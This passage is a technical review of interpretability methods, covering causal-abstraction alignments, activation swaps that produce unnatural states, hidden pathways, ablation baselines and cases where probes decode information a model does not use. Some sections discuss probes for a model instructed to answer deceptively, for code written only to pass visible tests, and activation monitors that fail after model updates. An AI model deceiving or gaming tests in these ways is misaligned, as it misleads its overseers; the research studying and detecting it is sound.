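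Rotations need this control too. In 2023, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on random networks and found that IIA stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the IIA of linear maps followed the language model's own accuracy much more closely than the IIA of nonlinear maps did, but it was sometimes higher than that accuracy.

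### Does a good alignment have to generalise?

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept Sutter and colleagues' theorem and relate it to an older debate. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also have the right causal relations to each other. The theorem is a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument because its maps respect causal relations.

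Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to let even unrestricted maps count as implementation, because someone who had such a map could control the network through the algorithm's variables. But they think implementation in this minimal sense may explain very little. People usually want an explanation to help them predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by checking each pair and then comparing the results, we can expect her to manage pairs of arrows too, provided she can tell up from down. A lookup table would give us no reason to expect this. They also cite 2025 work by Huang and colleagues, in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency.

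An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this view. When the test sentences contained none of the names used in training, even a complex nonlinear map produced no alignment for the untrained 410-million-parameter Pythia. For the trained model, the nonlinear map still aligned perfectly, and the rotation still aligned fairly well.

I don't think this answers the theorem, though. The theorem's map covers every possible input, so it would pass any test on new ones. Tests of generalisation can only rule out maps that training finds, and ordinary held-out data is often too easy a test. The maps that matched random networks, and those that matched both algorithms to a network trained on one, had all been scored on held-out swaps. New names were a harder test because they differed systematically from the training data, but that is one experiment on one model. Geiger, Harding and Icard also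 overstate how hard these maps are to find when they write that reversible networks could not learn them, which was true only of the algorithm that stores the first object.

The other reply is to restrict the map, which blocks the theorem because its proof needs a map that can send each mixed code anywhere. Geiger, Harding and Icard see some justification for linear maps, which may be closer to how networks themselves work, but they expect the right restriction to vary between systems and tasks. They mention small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols in layers, like an onion, where the size of a symbol's vector gives its position. They knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that had turned out to need a nonlinear map. If such variables exist, a rotation could miss them, so a low IIA is ambiguous in the same way as a linear probe's failure.

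## When an edited activation is one the model never produces

Even if researchers keep a model's later layers fixed, those layers may not compute as they normally do on an edited activation. They were trained on activations that real inputs produce, and an edit can create one that no input produces. For example, deleting the first copy from the activation (z, z) gives (0, 1) when z is 1. Swaps have the same problem. In the network that adds three numbers, the first and third numbers in every natural activation add up to the second, but swapping h₁ turned (3, 6, 3) into (9, 6, 3).

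Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that it is hard to edit activations without creating ones the model never produces. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, 1.41r from the centre. Swapping coordinates is guaranteed to give a natural activation only if every value of each coordinate can occur with every value of the others.

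### A dormant route to the right answer

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, constructed a small network in which a swap gives the predicted answer by a route the network never normally uses. The network copies its input x to its output:

h = (x, 0, x),  output = 2h₂ + h₃

The first number varies with the input, but the output ignores it, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant. The third carries x to the output. Now take the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected and dormant numbers, and swap along it from a source input x′:

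h′ = h + [v·(h_source − h)] v = ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

The output is (x′ − x) + x = x′, the same as if the researcher had swapped h₃. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, the activation becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5.

The same algebra works in larger networks. Let d be a disconnected direction, m a dormant one perpendicular to it, both of length 1, and v = (d + m)/√2. If W is the weight matrix that reads the activation, then Wd = 0, and m·h is the same for both inputs, so

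Wh′ = Wh + ½ [d·(h_source − h)] Wm

The direction d detects the difference between the inputs, and m turns it into an effect. Swapping along either one alone changes nothing.

Deletion can mislead in the same way. Removing v from (x, 0, x) leaves (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output is 0 for every input. The model then appears to depend entirely on v, although x normally reaches the output through h₃.

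Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model predicts "Mary", using a signal about which name came first. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to this prediction. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the signal inside that MLP and another in the running total after layer 8. The MLP holds 3,072 numbers but outputs only 768, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions are disconnected from its output. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

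| What they swapped | Inside the MLP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the running total, "connected" means readable by three attention heads that earlier work had linked to the task. The direction in the running total still works when its disconnected part is removed. The MLP direction loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, and swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so the original MLP direction's effect is poor evidence that the MLP had learned anything about the task.

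### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that the test for this illusion also rejects genuine directions. In the small network, the direction of h₃ splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along the connected part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains.

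This objection is weaker than it looks, because the 20% comes from leaving the connected part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues swap along the whole line that part defines, which is equivalent to rescaling the part to length 1, and the output is then 5 again. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the supposed illusion larger, but here rescaling removes it. But the illusory direction v also passes the rescaled test, because this output depends on only one direction of the activation. We therefore can't tell from this small network whether the test works.

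Their broader argument is that v is also a legitimate description of the network. With a = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and b = (h₁ − h₂)/√2, the output becomes

√2a − √2b + h₃ = x − x + x

On this description, the direction v carries the input to the output, and a second route cancels it. Makelov and colleagues accept this description for the small network. For GPT-2 they consider it unlikely, because strong signals that cancel almost exactly should be rare. They also expect such directions in every MLP between two components that exchange a signal, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs took part in the task.

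Wu and colleagues also point out that the swap inside the MLP changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. But a drop in the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% would halve the model's preference without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components often share a signal, so a component that consistently shifts the preference by half matters.

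Wu and colleagues also got 4% inside the MLP and 70% in the running total, but the two groups disagree about how to describe what the MLP does. On either description, the swap along v separates quantities that always vary together in natural activations, so its success doesn't show that the MLP normally passes on the signal. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) also cites the swap as a successful edit that fails to identify the natural mechanism.

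### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues measured how far common edits move activations from their natural distribution. They used the Earth Mover's Distance, the least average movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. For each edit, they compared the edited activations with natural activations of the kind the edit should have produced. As a baseline, they compared natural activations with each other. They tested three edits in language models: adding the difference between two class means, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and swapping along directions found by DAS. The distance exceeded the baseline for all three.

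Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found that effective steering vectors in two models were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change between the two conditions. Vectors of natural length had little effect.

An edited activation can be far from any natural one without being misleading. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if later layers respond as though it were absent, and pernicious if it activates pathways that natural inputs do not, or changes behaviour in contexts the researcher did not test. They stress that the harm depends on the claim the experiment has to support. In the small copying network, swapping h₃ from 5 into 1 gives (1, 0, 5), which is also unnatural because h₁ and h₃ are equal in every natural activation. This divergence is harmless because the output ignores h₁. The pernicious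 swap along v gives (3, 2, 1), which is 2.4 from the nearest natural activation, closer than the harmless swap at 2.8.

Their example has three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network outputs "A" if any unit is active. Natural inputs of class A activate the first or the second unit, and natural inputs of class B activate none. Adding the difference between the class means to one of the class B activations produces "A", but only by activating the third unit, which no natural input does. In an extended version of the network, the same edited activation produces a third output, "C", once a context value exceeds 0.75. Natural activations produce "C" only when that value exceeds 1.25. A researcher who tested only low context values would miss this.

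To keep edited activations closer to natural ones, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS. They average the natural activations that have the values the swap should produce, call the result h_CL, and penalise the swapped activation ĥ by

½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this penalty reduced the divergence without reducing IIA. On synthetic data, Grant and colleagues trained the alignment using only a version of the penalty. The distance along the relevant directions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, IIA stayed above 99%, and the alignments transferred better to new classes. They caution that a smaller divergence does not rule out hidden pathways. The method also needs natural examples of the intended result, which are usually missing for deletions.

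### Planting hidden pathways in language models

Researchers normally cannot tell which successful edits used a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by adding pathways to four pretrained models: GPT-2 Small, two sizes of Pythia, and Qwen2.5-7B. Each added unit computes

max(0, u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later MLP, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly more than the largest value of u·x on any test prompt. The units are therefore silent on every unedited prompt. After an edit, Liu and Chen switch them off and see whether the answer changes back. If it does, the edit had succeeded by the wrong route. The rest of the model's mechanism stays unknown, but this part of the truth is exact.

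Their detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), does not use this knowledge. It records the range of each later neuron during natural runs that end in the same answer. It then repeats the edited run with every neuron held within its range:

HPC = max(0, margin − margin with neurons held) / median natural margin

The margin is how strongly the model prefers the answer it gives. A variant first moves the later activations towards similar natural ones. This step can also correct unnatural combinations.

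Liu and Chen tested subject–verb agreement and the choice between "he" and "she". The table covers only successful edits. The first three results columns give AUROC ranges across models and tasks, where 0.5 is chance. The last column gives the share of wrong-route successes with HPC above 1.

| Planted pathway | Distance to nearest natural activation | HPC | HPC variant | Caught by HPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
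| Pushes single neurons outside their ranges | 0.21–0.62 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 | 80–94% |
| Only the combination of neurons is unnatural | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 | 0–2.6% |

Distance at the edited layer was often worse than chance at telling wrong-route successes from genuine ones, because the wrong-route successes tended to be closer to natural activations, as in the copying network. In a separate synthetic test, distance measures set to catch 90% of pernicious edits also flagged 93–100% of harmless ones, while HPC flagged no harmless ones. This is a problem for tools such as *reward-lens* (2026), which labels an edit pernicious if the activation is far from the natural distribution and the edit has a large effect.

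HPC's high scores in the first row should be discounted somewhat, because for one type of planted pathway, holding neurons in range is almost the same operation as switching the pathway off. Liu and Chen themselves treat that type as a sanity check. The second row is a harder test, and HPC often failed it.

DAS readily found the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathways pushed single neurons out of range, they supplied more than half of the margin in 81–100% of DAS's successes. On the agreement task, that share of successes ranged from under 1% to 76%. In GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural later activations reduced the share on the pronoun task from nearly 100% to under 5%. These figures describe what an optimiser does when an easy shortcut exists, and don't measure how often models contain one.

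In unmodified models, HPC exceeded 1 for at most 0.8% of successes with ordinary swaps and mean differences. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from the most obvious directions, HPC exceeded 1 for 49 of 154 successes on agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, but for none of 2,232 successes across three tasks in the larger Pythia. They call the Qwen cases candidates, since later layers may also compensate when HPC holds neurons in range. The low rates elsewhere are reassuring only about pathways visible in single neurons. Liu and Chen also tested no deletions, so we can't infer from their results how often amnesic probing goes wrong in this way.

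### Zero, the mean or another input's value

Every deletion replaces the old value with another. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the average, and resampling uses the value from another randomly chosen input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. It deletes information about the input, and it can "spoof" later layers by giving them false or contradictory information. Spoofing may explain part of the damage LEACE did to Pythia 12B.

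The example with one bit stored twice shows how much the choice matters. These are accuracies after replacing only the first coordinate:

| Model | Zero | Mean (0.5) | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the first coordinate | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Adds them, threshold 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Adds them, threshold 1.2 | 50% | 100% | 75% |

Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling can each create an activation that the model never produces. Zero may be far outside a component's usual range, and the mean may fall in a gap between its usual values. Resampling uses a value that does occur, but that value can be inconsistent with the rest of the activation, for example when the first copy encodes 1 and the second encodes 0.

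Li and Janson propose replacing a component with whichever constant does the least harm. No replacement that ignores the input can do better on average, because a random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses from constants, which can't be lower than the smallest of them. On the task with Mary and John, for the median component of GPT-2, the loss from the best constant was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 33.0% of that from mean ablation and 17.7% of that from resampling. The excess must come from spoofing, so most of the harm measured by the older methods did not come from missing information. Resampling did worse than the mean, although it uses only values that the component produces.

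The best constant is the right choice for testing whether a model could work without a component's information, but it is less suited to testing whether the model uses the component. The model with a threshold of 1.2 adds both copies on every input, yet replacing one copy with a constant of 0.5 doesn't change its accuracy.

The difference between zero and mean ablation depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the accuracy lost from setting the most selective 1% of units to zero with the accuracy lost from setting them to their means. The two losses correlated at 0.988–0.999 in five models whose average activations are close to zero, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages often are not. Amnesic probing involves the same choice. The simplest projection sets an activation's value along a direction to zero, while LEACE gives every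 activation the average value along the direction it uses for measurement.

### Whether refitting solves the problem

A refitted readout does not face unfamiliar activations, because researchers train it on the edited ones. That removes the off-distribution problem for the new readout, but the result no longer describes the old one. In the copying network, where h = (x, 0, x), a new linear readout recovers the input after any of these deletions:

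| Deleted | Edited activation | Original output | Best refitted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁, disconnected | (0, 0, x) | x | x |
| h₃, the normal route | (x, 0, 0) | 0 | x |
| v, the illusory direction | (x/2, −x/2, x) | 0 | x |

The refitted readout correctly shows that x survives each time, but it doesn't distinguish the normal route from a disconnected copy. The original readout does, though it makes v look as important as h₃. Retraining all the later layers would have the same drawback as refitting the readout, because the new layers could learn to use h₁.

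Holding h₂ at its natural value of zero distinguishes the last two rows without changing any weights. The output then returns to x when v is deleted, but stays at 0 when h₃ is deleted. This works in the copying network because the hidden route runs through a single number whose natural value is known. HPC applies the same idea to thousands of neurons at once.

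## Trained networks in which decodability and use come apart

Swapping the whole activation at one position avoids the risk of choosing a direction that activates a dormant pathway. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, made such swaps in a vision transformer. This kind of network cuts an image into square patches and holds one activation, called a token, for each patch. An extra token, CLS, gathers information from the others, and the output layer computes the answer from CLS. Huang and Chang trained the network to count up to ten black shapes, until it made no errors on training or test images.

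They then ran the model on an image with two objects, A and B, and on a copy without B. At each layer, they moved one token's activation from one run to the other and checked whether the answer changed. They also trained linear probes to predict the count from a single token.

| Token | Layers | Linear probe for the count | Effect of a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Middle | Weak, but rising | Answer changes to the other image's count |
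| Object | Final | Above 90% | None |
| CLS | Middle | Above 90% | None |
| CLS | Final | Above 90% | Answer changes to the other image's count |

The first row is surprising because object A is in both images, yet moving its token from the two-object run made the network answer 2 for an image with one object. The token must therefore contain some information about the rest of the image, despite the probe's low accuracy. The probe's task was harder than the swap's. It had to distinguish ten counts using activations of 768 numbers, with only 750 training images, while the swap only needs a difference between two images. The information may also be partial, since moving one token from a three-object image into a one-object image raised the answer to 2 but never to 3.

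The two rows with no effect are weaker evidence than they look. After the last layer, object tokens can't affect the answer, because the output layer uses only CLS. When the count in CLS is swapped in the middle layers, later attention probably still writes the count from the object tokens into CLS, as Huang and Chang suggest, and this would overwrite or outweigh the swapped value. The network may still use the count that CLS holds at that point. The experiments cover 20 image pairs and one trained network.

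Jiang's most decodable layer was likewise not the most fragile one. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a probe on Chameleon-7B was 100% accurate at all 32 layers, although interventions located the causal hub at layer 5.

### Nested brackets

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers on strings such as ([{}]). The networks had two layers, one attention head per layer and at most 64 numbers per activation. To close a bracket correctly, a network must match the type of the most recent bracket still open. Probes on the last layer partly predicted the current nesting depth (a correlation of 0.67 with the true value) and the distance between two brackets in the nested structure (0.35).

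Deleting the directions for depth did no harm in the harder versions of the task. The table shows the results for distance.

| Directions deleted, out of 64 | Points lost, distance directions | Points lost, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 | 19.7 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 48.5 |
| 32 | 45.8 | 75.1 |

Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered performance by 96.7 points, while blocking attention to a random position lowered it by 1.4. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the networks depend on the single attention link to the matching bracket and hardly on the decoded directions.

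Random deletions did a lot of damage, so the harmless deletions must have hit directions that the output barely depends on. But these directions were deleted at the end of the last layer, after the attention step that finds the opening bracket, so the deletions could not disturb that step. When Sharma and colleagues instead removed the directions from the vectors that attention uses to choose a position, the share of attention on the correct bracket fell by 0.78 with 8 dimensions removed and by 0.89 with 32. They accept that attention probably uses the decodable structure. However, they did not compare this edit with removing random directions, and removing eight random directions had been destructive in the other test. Their results show that the output layer does not need depth and distance, but leave open whether attention does.

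### A truth probe and the features behind it

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model they instructed to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements are true. A probe with direction w at layer 20 separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They used a sparse autoencoder, in which fᵢ is the strength of feature i on a given input and dᵢ is its direction. The probe's score is then approximately

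w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 16,384 features by the size of w·dᵢ, which they call alignment with the probe. They also ranked them by gradient, meaning how much the model's preference for "True" over "False" responds to a small change in fᵢ. The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features. They then deleted 16 features at a time and counted how many answers changed.

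| Deleted | Answers changed | Change in the frozen probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 features chosen by alignment and strength | 17.6% | 40% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| 16 features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 6% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Deleting the most aligned features removed more of the activation (13.9% of its length, against 5.7%), so the size of the edit doesn't explain the difference between the second and third rows. The model also kept answering "True" or "False" throughout. The gap was narrower on statements that weren't used to choose the features. There, deleting features high in both rankings changed 12.2% of answers, and deleting an equal number that ranked high only for the probe changed 8.5%.

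Deleting the whole probe direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the model evidently depends on that direction, although the paper's title suggests that it doesn't use what the probe finds. Ranking features by alignment failed because it ignores their activation strength, fᵢ. An inactive feature with an alignment of 0.9 adds nothing to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and a strength of 5 adds 1.5. Once the selection took strength into account, the same features had the largest effect on both the probe and the answers. Tiwari and colleagues also blame the use of alignment without activation strength, rather than probes in general.

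The deletions also did more than make the model worse at telling true statements from false ones. In one run on 800 statements, deleting the features high in both rankings changed 86 of 710 "True" answers to "False" but only 4 of 90 "False" answers to "True". Part of this imbalance may be a shift that affects all statements alike, because deletion sets a feature to zero instead of its average.

The same procedure didn't work for a probe on Qwen3-8B that detects code written only to pass the visible tests. The sparse autoencoder preserved 26% of the probe's margin. Deleting features changed about a third of the probe's decisions on reconstructed activations but almost none on the real ones. Testing a probe through a sparse autoencoder therefore requires first checking that the autoencoder retains what the probe detects.

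### When the answer is wrong and the probe is right

A dissociation can also appear without any edit, when a model answers wrongly but a probe on its activations gives the right answer. The information can still reach the output in such cases. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* gives an example in which z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the final activation is z itself, and the model's scores for the answers 0 and 1 are 0 and z − 2. The model always answers 0, even when z is 1, although its score for the answer 1 depends on z.

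| z | Score for answer 0 | Score for answer 1 | Model's answer | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 (wrong) | 1 |

The probe is right every time the model is wrong. But the score for answer 1 is −1 when z is 1 and −2 when z is 0, so a decoder trained on the scores would be right every time too. Nothing is lost until the model picks the higher score. The information lost between the final activation R and the scores S is

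H(Z|S) − H(Z|R)

where H is the uncertainty about Z that remains once S or R is known. Here both terms are zero.

The paper tried to measure this loss in Pythia-1.4B. Each prompt listed six names, each with a task, then asked for the task of one name. On the 193 test prompts that the fully trained model got wrong, a decoder trained on the final activation had no detectable advantage over one trained on the scores of the 25 candidate tasks. The log loss of the decoder trained on the scores was 0.007 lower, with an interval from 0.179 lower to 0.162 higher.

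This null result is weak because both decoders were poor. They identified the right task in 14.0% and 18.1% of cases, while random guessing among the six listed tasks would give 16.7%. At an early checkpoint, the decoder that used the scores beat the one that used the activations by 1.8 in log loss. The data processing inequality rules this out for ideal decoders, so the activation decoder, which had 20 training examples per candidate, must have fitted badly.

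Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, measured how well the difference between the log-probabilities of the model's two possible answers separates the two classes, wherever the threshold lies. The counterexample doesn't affect this measure, because there the difference would separate the classes perfectly. One task was to judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". The table gives AUROC, converted from the related measure d′ that Laubrock reports, before and after supervised fine-tuning (training on example conversations).

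| Model | Probe, before and after | Answers before | Answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 71% | 99% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 100% | 27% | 100% |

Before fine-tuning, Apertus gave "True" a higher score for the false statement than for the true one in almost three quarters of comparisons. Both models answered "False" nearly every time, but that bias can't reverse the order of the scores. A probe trained on statements without "not" made the same reversed judgments on negated ones, because it detected whether the city and country matched and ignored the negation. The models' answers may have followed the same information, though Laubrock did not check this statement by statement.

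### Did fine-tuning change the readout or the representation?

Laubrock copied activations from a fine-tuned model into its earlier version to find out what fine-tuning changed. From about the middle layers on, copying only the activations after the statement (at the instruction to answer in one word and the cue "Answer:") transferred nearly all the improvement. This fits the idea that fine-tuning changes how a model turns what it represents into an answer.

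In OLMo 2, however, copying only the statement's own activations at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement, even though all the later layers still came from the earlier version. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement. In Apertus, copying the statement's own activations never transferred more than 23%. Probe accuracy didn't reveal this difference because it was already 100% in every version, so it couldn't rise when information became easier for the model to use.

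In another task, Laubrock asked six families of models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but so did simple classifiers based on word frequencies, so the probes' success is weak evidence of what the models had computed. The models' own answers were often near chance, and fine-tuning made them worse on average. For summaries of textbook chapters, fine-tuning lowered the AUROC of Apertus from 62% to 49%. Copying the fine-tuned model's activations for the text into the earlier version at layer 16 changed nothing, but copying those for the question after the text lowered AUROC to 38%. This is lower than either version scored on its own, so a hybrid of two models can behave in ways that neither does. In the lower layers of Apertus, the text's activations accounted for part of the decline.

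Laubrock also fine-tuned OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 correctly labelled judgments of news articles. The added judgments raised AUROC on new articles from 42% to over 99%, but lowered it on chat messages from 51% to 34%. The features that mark AI-written news evidently don't mark AI-written chat in the same way. Like retraining a task head, this fine-tuning shows what a model can learn to use, but not what the original model was using.

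### Frozen and refitted probes across training checkpoints

Further training is harder to interpret than an ablation because it changes the activations and the later layers together. A frozen probe can fail on the new activations while the later layers, which were trained with them, still work.

In the reinforcement learning run from *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, refitting removed only about half of the frozen probe's loss. The model itself, a version of Olmo-3-7B, also got worse at recalling one of ten listed tasks, with accuracy falling from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps. The probes can't explain that fall because neither measures what the later layers do with the activation.

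Refitting recovered much more in a larger comparison. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes to detect things like harmful requests and personal information in two language models, froze the probes, and updated the models in twelve ways. The table shows how often a probe's AUROC dropped by at least 0.05.

| Update | Share of frozen probes with a large drop |
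|---|---|
| Storing the weights at lower precision | 1.9% |
| Fine-tuning with small added weight matrices (LoRA) | 43% |
| The same, on a model already stored at lower precision | 54% |

In the 42 cases where Duan trained a new probe, the new probe recovered a median of 98.1% of the loss, so the information was mostly still there in a different form. In a separate test, a mapping from the new activations back to the old ones, fitted without labels, repaired all 111 frozen probes that needed it.

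Sometimes a frozen probe fails after a model update only because its threshold is wrong. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that after some updates, refitting the probe changed AUROC by a median of at most 0.01, but the frozen threshold no longer gave the intended false-alarm rate.

Interventions at successive checkpoints can also mislead about when a model starts to use what a probe finds. In Pythia-1.4B, researchers steered the model by adding a direction towards the task that a probe had decoded. This corrected 3 of 324 wrong answers after 1,000 training steps, 56 of 298 after 8,000 and 174 of 271 after 143,000. Random directions of the same length corrected 5, 12 and 21. But when the researchers supplied the correct task instead of the probe's guess, steering already corrected 239 of 298 answers at 8,000 steps. Much of the later gain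 may therefore come from better guesses by the probe.

### Attention heads that pass three tests and fail a fourth

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, asked for more than use. If an attention head holds the instruction "add", moving its activation into a prompt that asks for subtraction should make the model add. Quirke looked for such heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. Each head or set of heads went through four tests:

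1. Set its output to zero and see whether the model gets worse at one kind of question in particular.
2. Train a probe on its output to identify the kind of question.
3. Restore its original output, either in the prompt or in the answer, and see how much of the damage disappears.
4. Move its output into a prompt that asks for a different operation.

Quirke's worked example is Qwen2.5-7B answering questions about adding and subtracting clock times. Silencing five attention heads divided the probability of the right answer by 6.5 on these questions and by at most 1.6 on other kinds. Restoring the most important head's output in the prompt repaired 82% of the damage caused by silencing it. Quirke then moved that head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, and the probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by a factor of 3.4. In a control where both prompts asked for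 the same operation, the factor was 3.8, so the head had carried over a good deal of the source prompt but nothing specific to addition. This may be because the head is in the model's first layer, where outputs are still close to a mixture of the input words.

In Quirke's main comparison, eight heads or sets of heads passed the restoration test in the prompt, but all eight failed the transfer test. Some of the moved outputs had almost no effect, some pushed the answer the wrong way, and the rest did no better than the controls. The transfer tests covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type.

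In the restoration test, restoring a head's output everywhere undoes the deletion, so it has to repair all the damage. The test is informative only when the output is restored separately on the prompt and on the answer, because this shows when the model depends on the head.

Failing the transfer test doesn't show that a head is unused, either. A model could rely on a head whose output works only in combination with the rest of its prompt. The test may also be too insensitive. A vector known to represent a task raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt didn't specify the task, but had no effect when the prompt specified the opposite task. In a small network that Quirke trained for comparison, a similar edit overrode the prompt in one of three training runs, and the other two were inconclusive. Quirke therefore doesn't claim that the large models have no transferable state.

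### Which dissociations survive stronger tests

| Study | Does the edit depend on a probe's direction? | Error that the design guards against | Error that remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Chang | No, it swaps whole tokens | Missing the direction that the model uses | Other tokens hold copies, or later layers overwrite the swap |
| Sharma and colleagues | Yes for depth and distance, no for blocked attention | Blaming the property for harm that any deletion would do | The model used the property before the point of deletion |
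| Tiwari and colleagues | Yes, through the ranking of features | Mistaking a larger edit for a more relevant one | Copies survive, or zero is a misleading replacement |
| Laubrock | No | Mistaking a biased threshold for lost information | Hybrids of two versions behave unlike either |
| Quirke | No, it edits whole heads | Mistaking a transfer of general context for a transfer of the operation | The transfer test is too insensitive |

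Claims that rest on probe directions weaken the most under further testing. Tiwari and colleagues found that the model does depend on the probe's direction as a whole, and Sharma and colleagues found signs that attention uses directions that had seemed inert. Neither study reports training a new probe after the deletions, so copies of the property could also have survived. Huang and Chang's finding that object tokens are influential doesn't depend on a probe's direction. Their finding that these tokens are weakly decodable does depend on the probe, however, and a better probe might overturn it.

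Laubrock's negated statements are the strongest case of a model holding information that it doesn't use properly. The earlier versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus gave their poor answers without any edit, so surviving copies, later repair, collateral damage and unnatural activations can't explain them. The copying experiments are open to some of these objections, but they concern where fine-tuning made its changes, and the mismatch between probe and answer existed before any copying.
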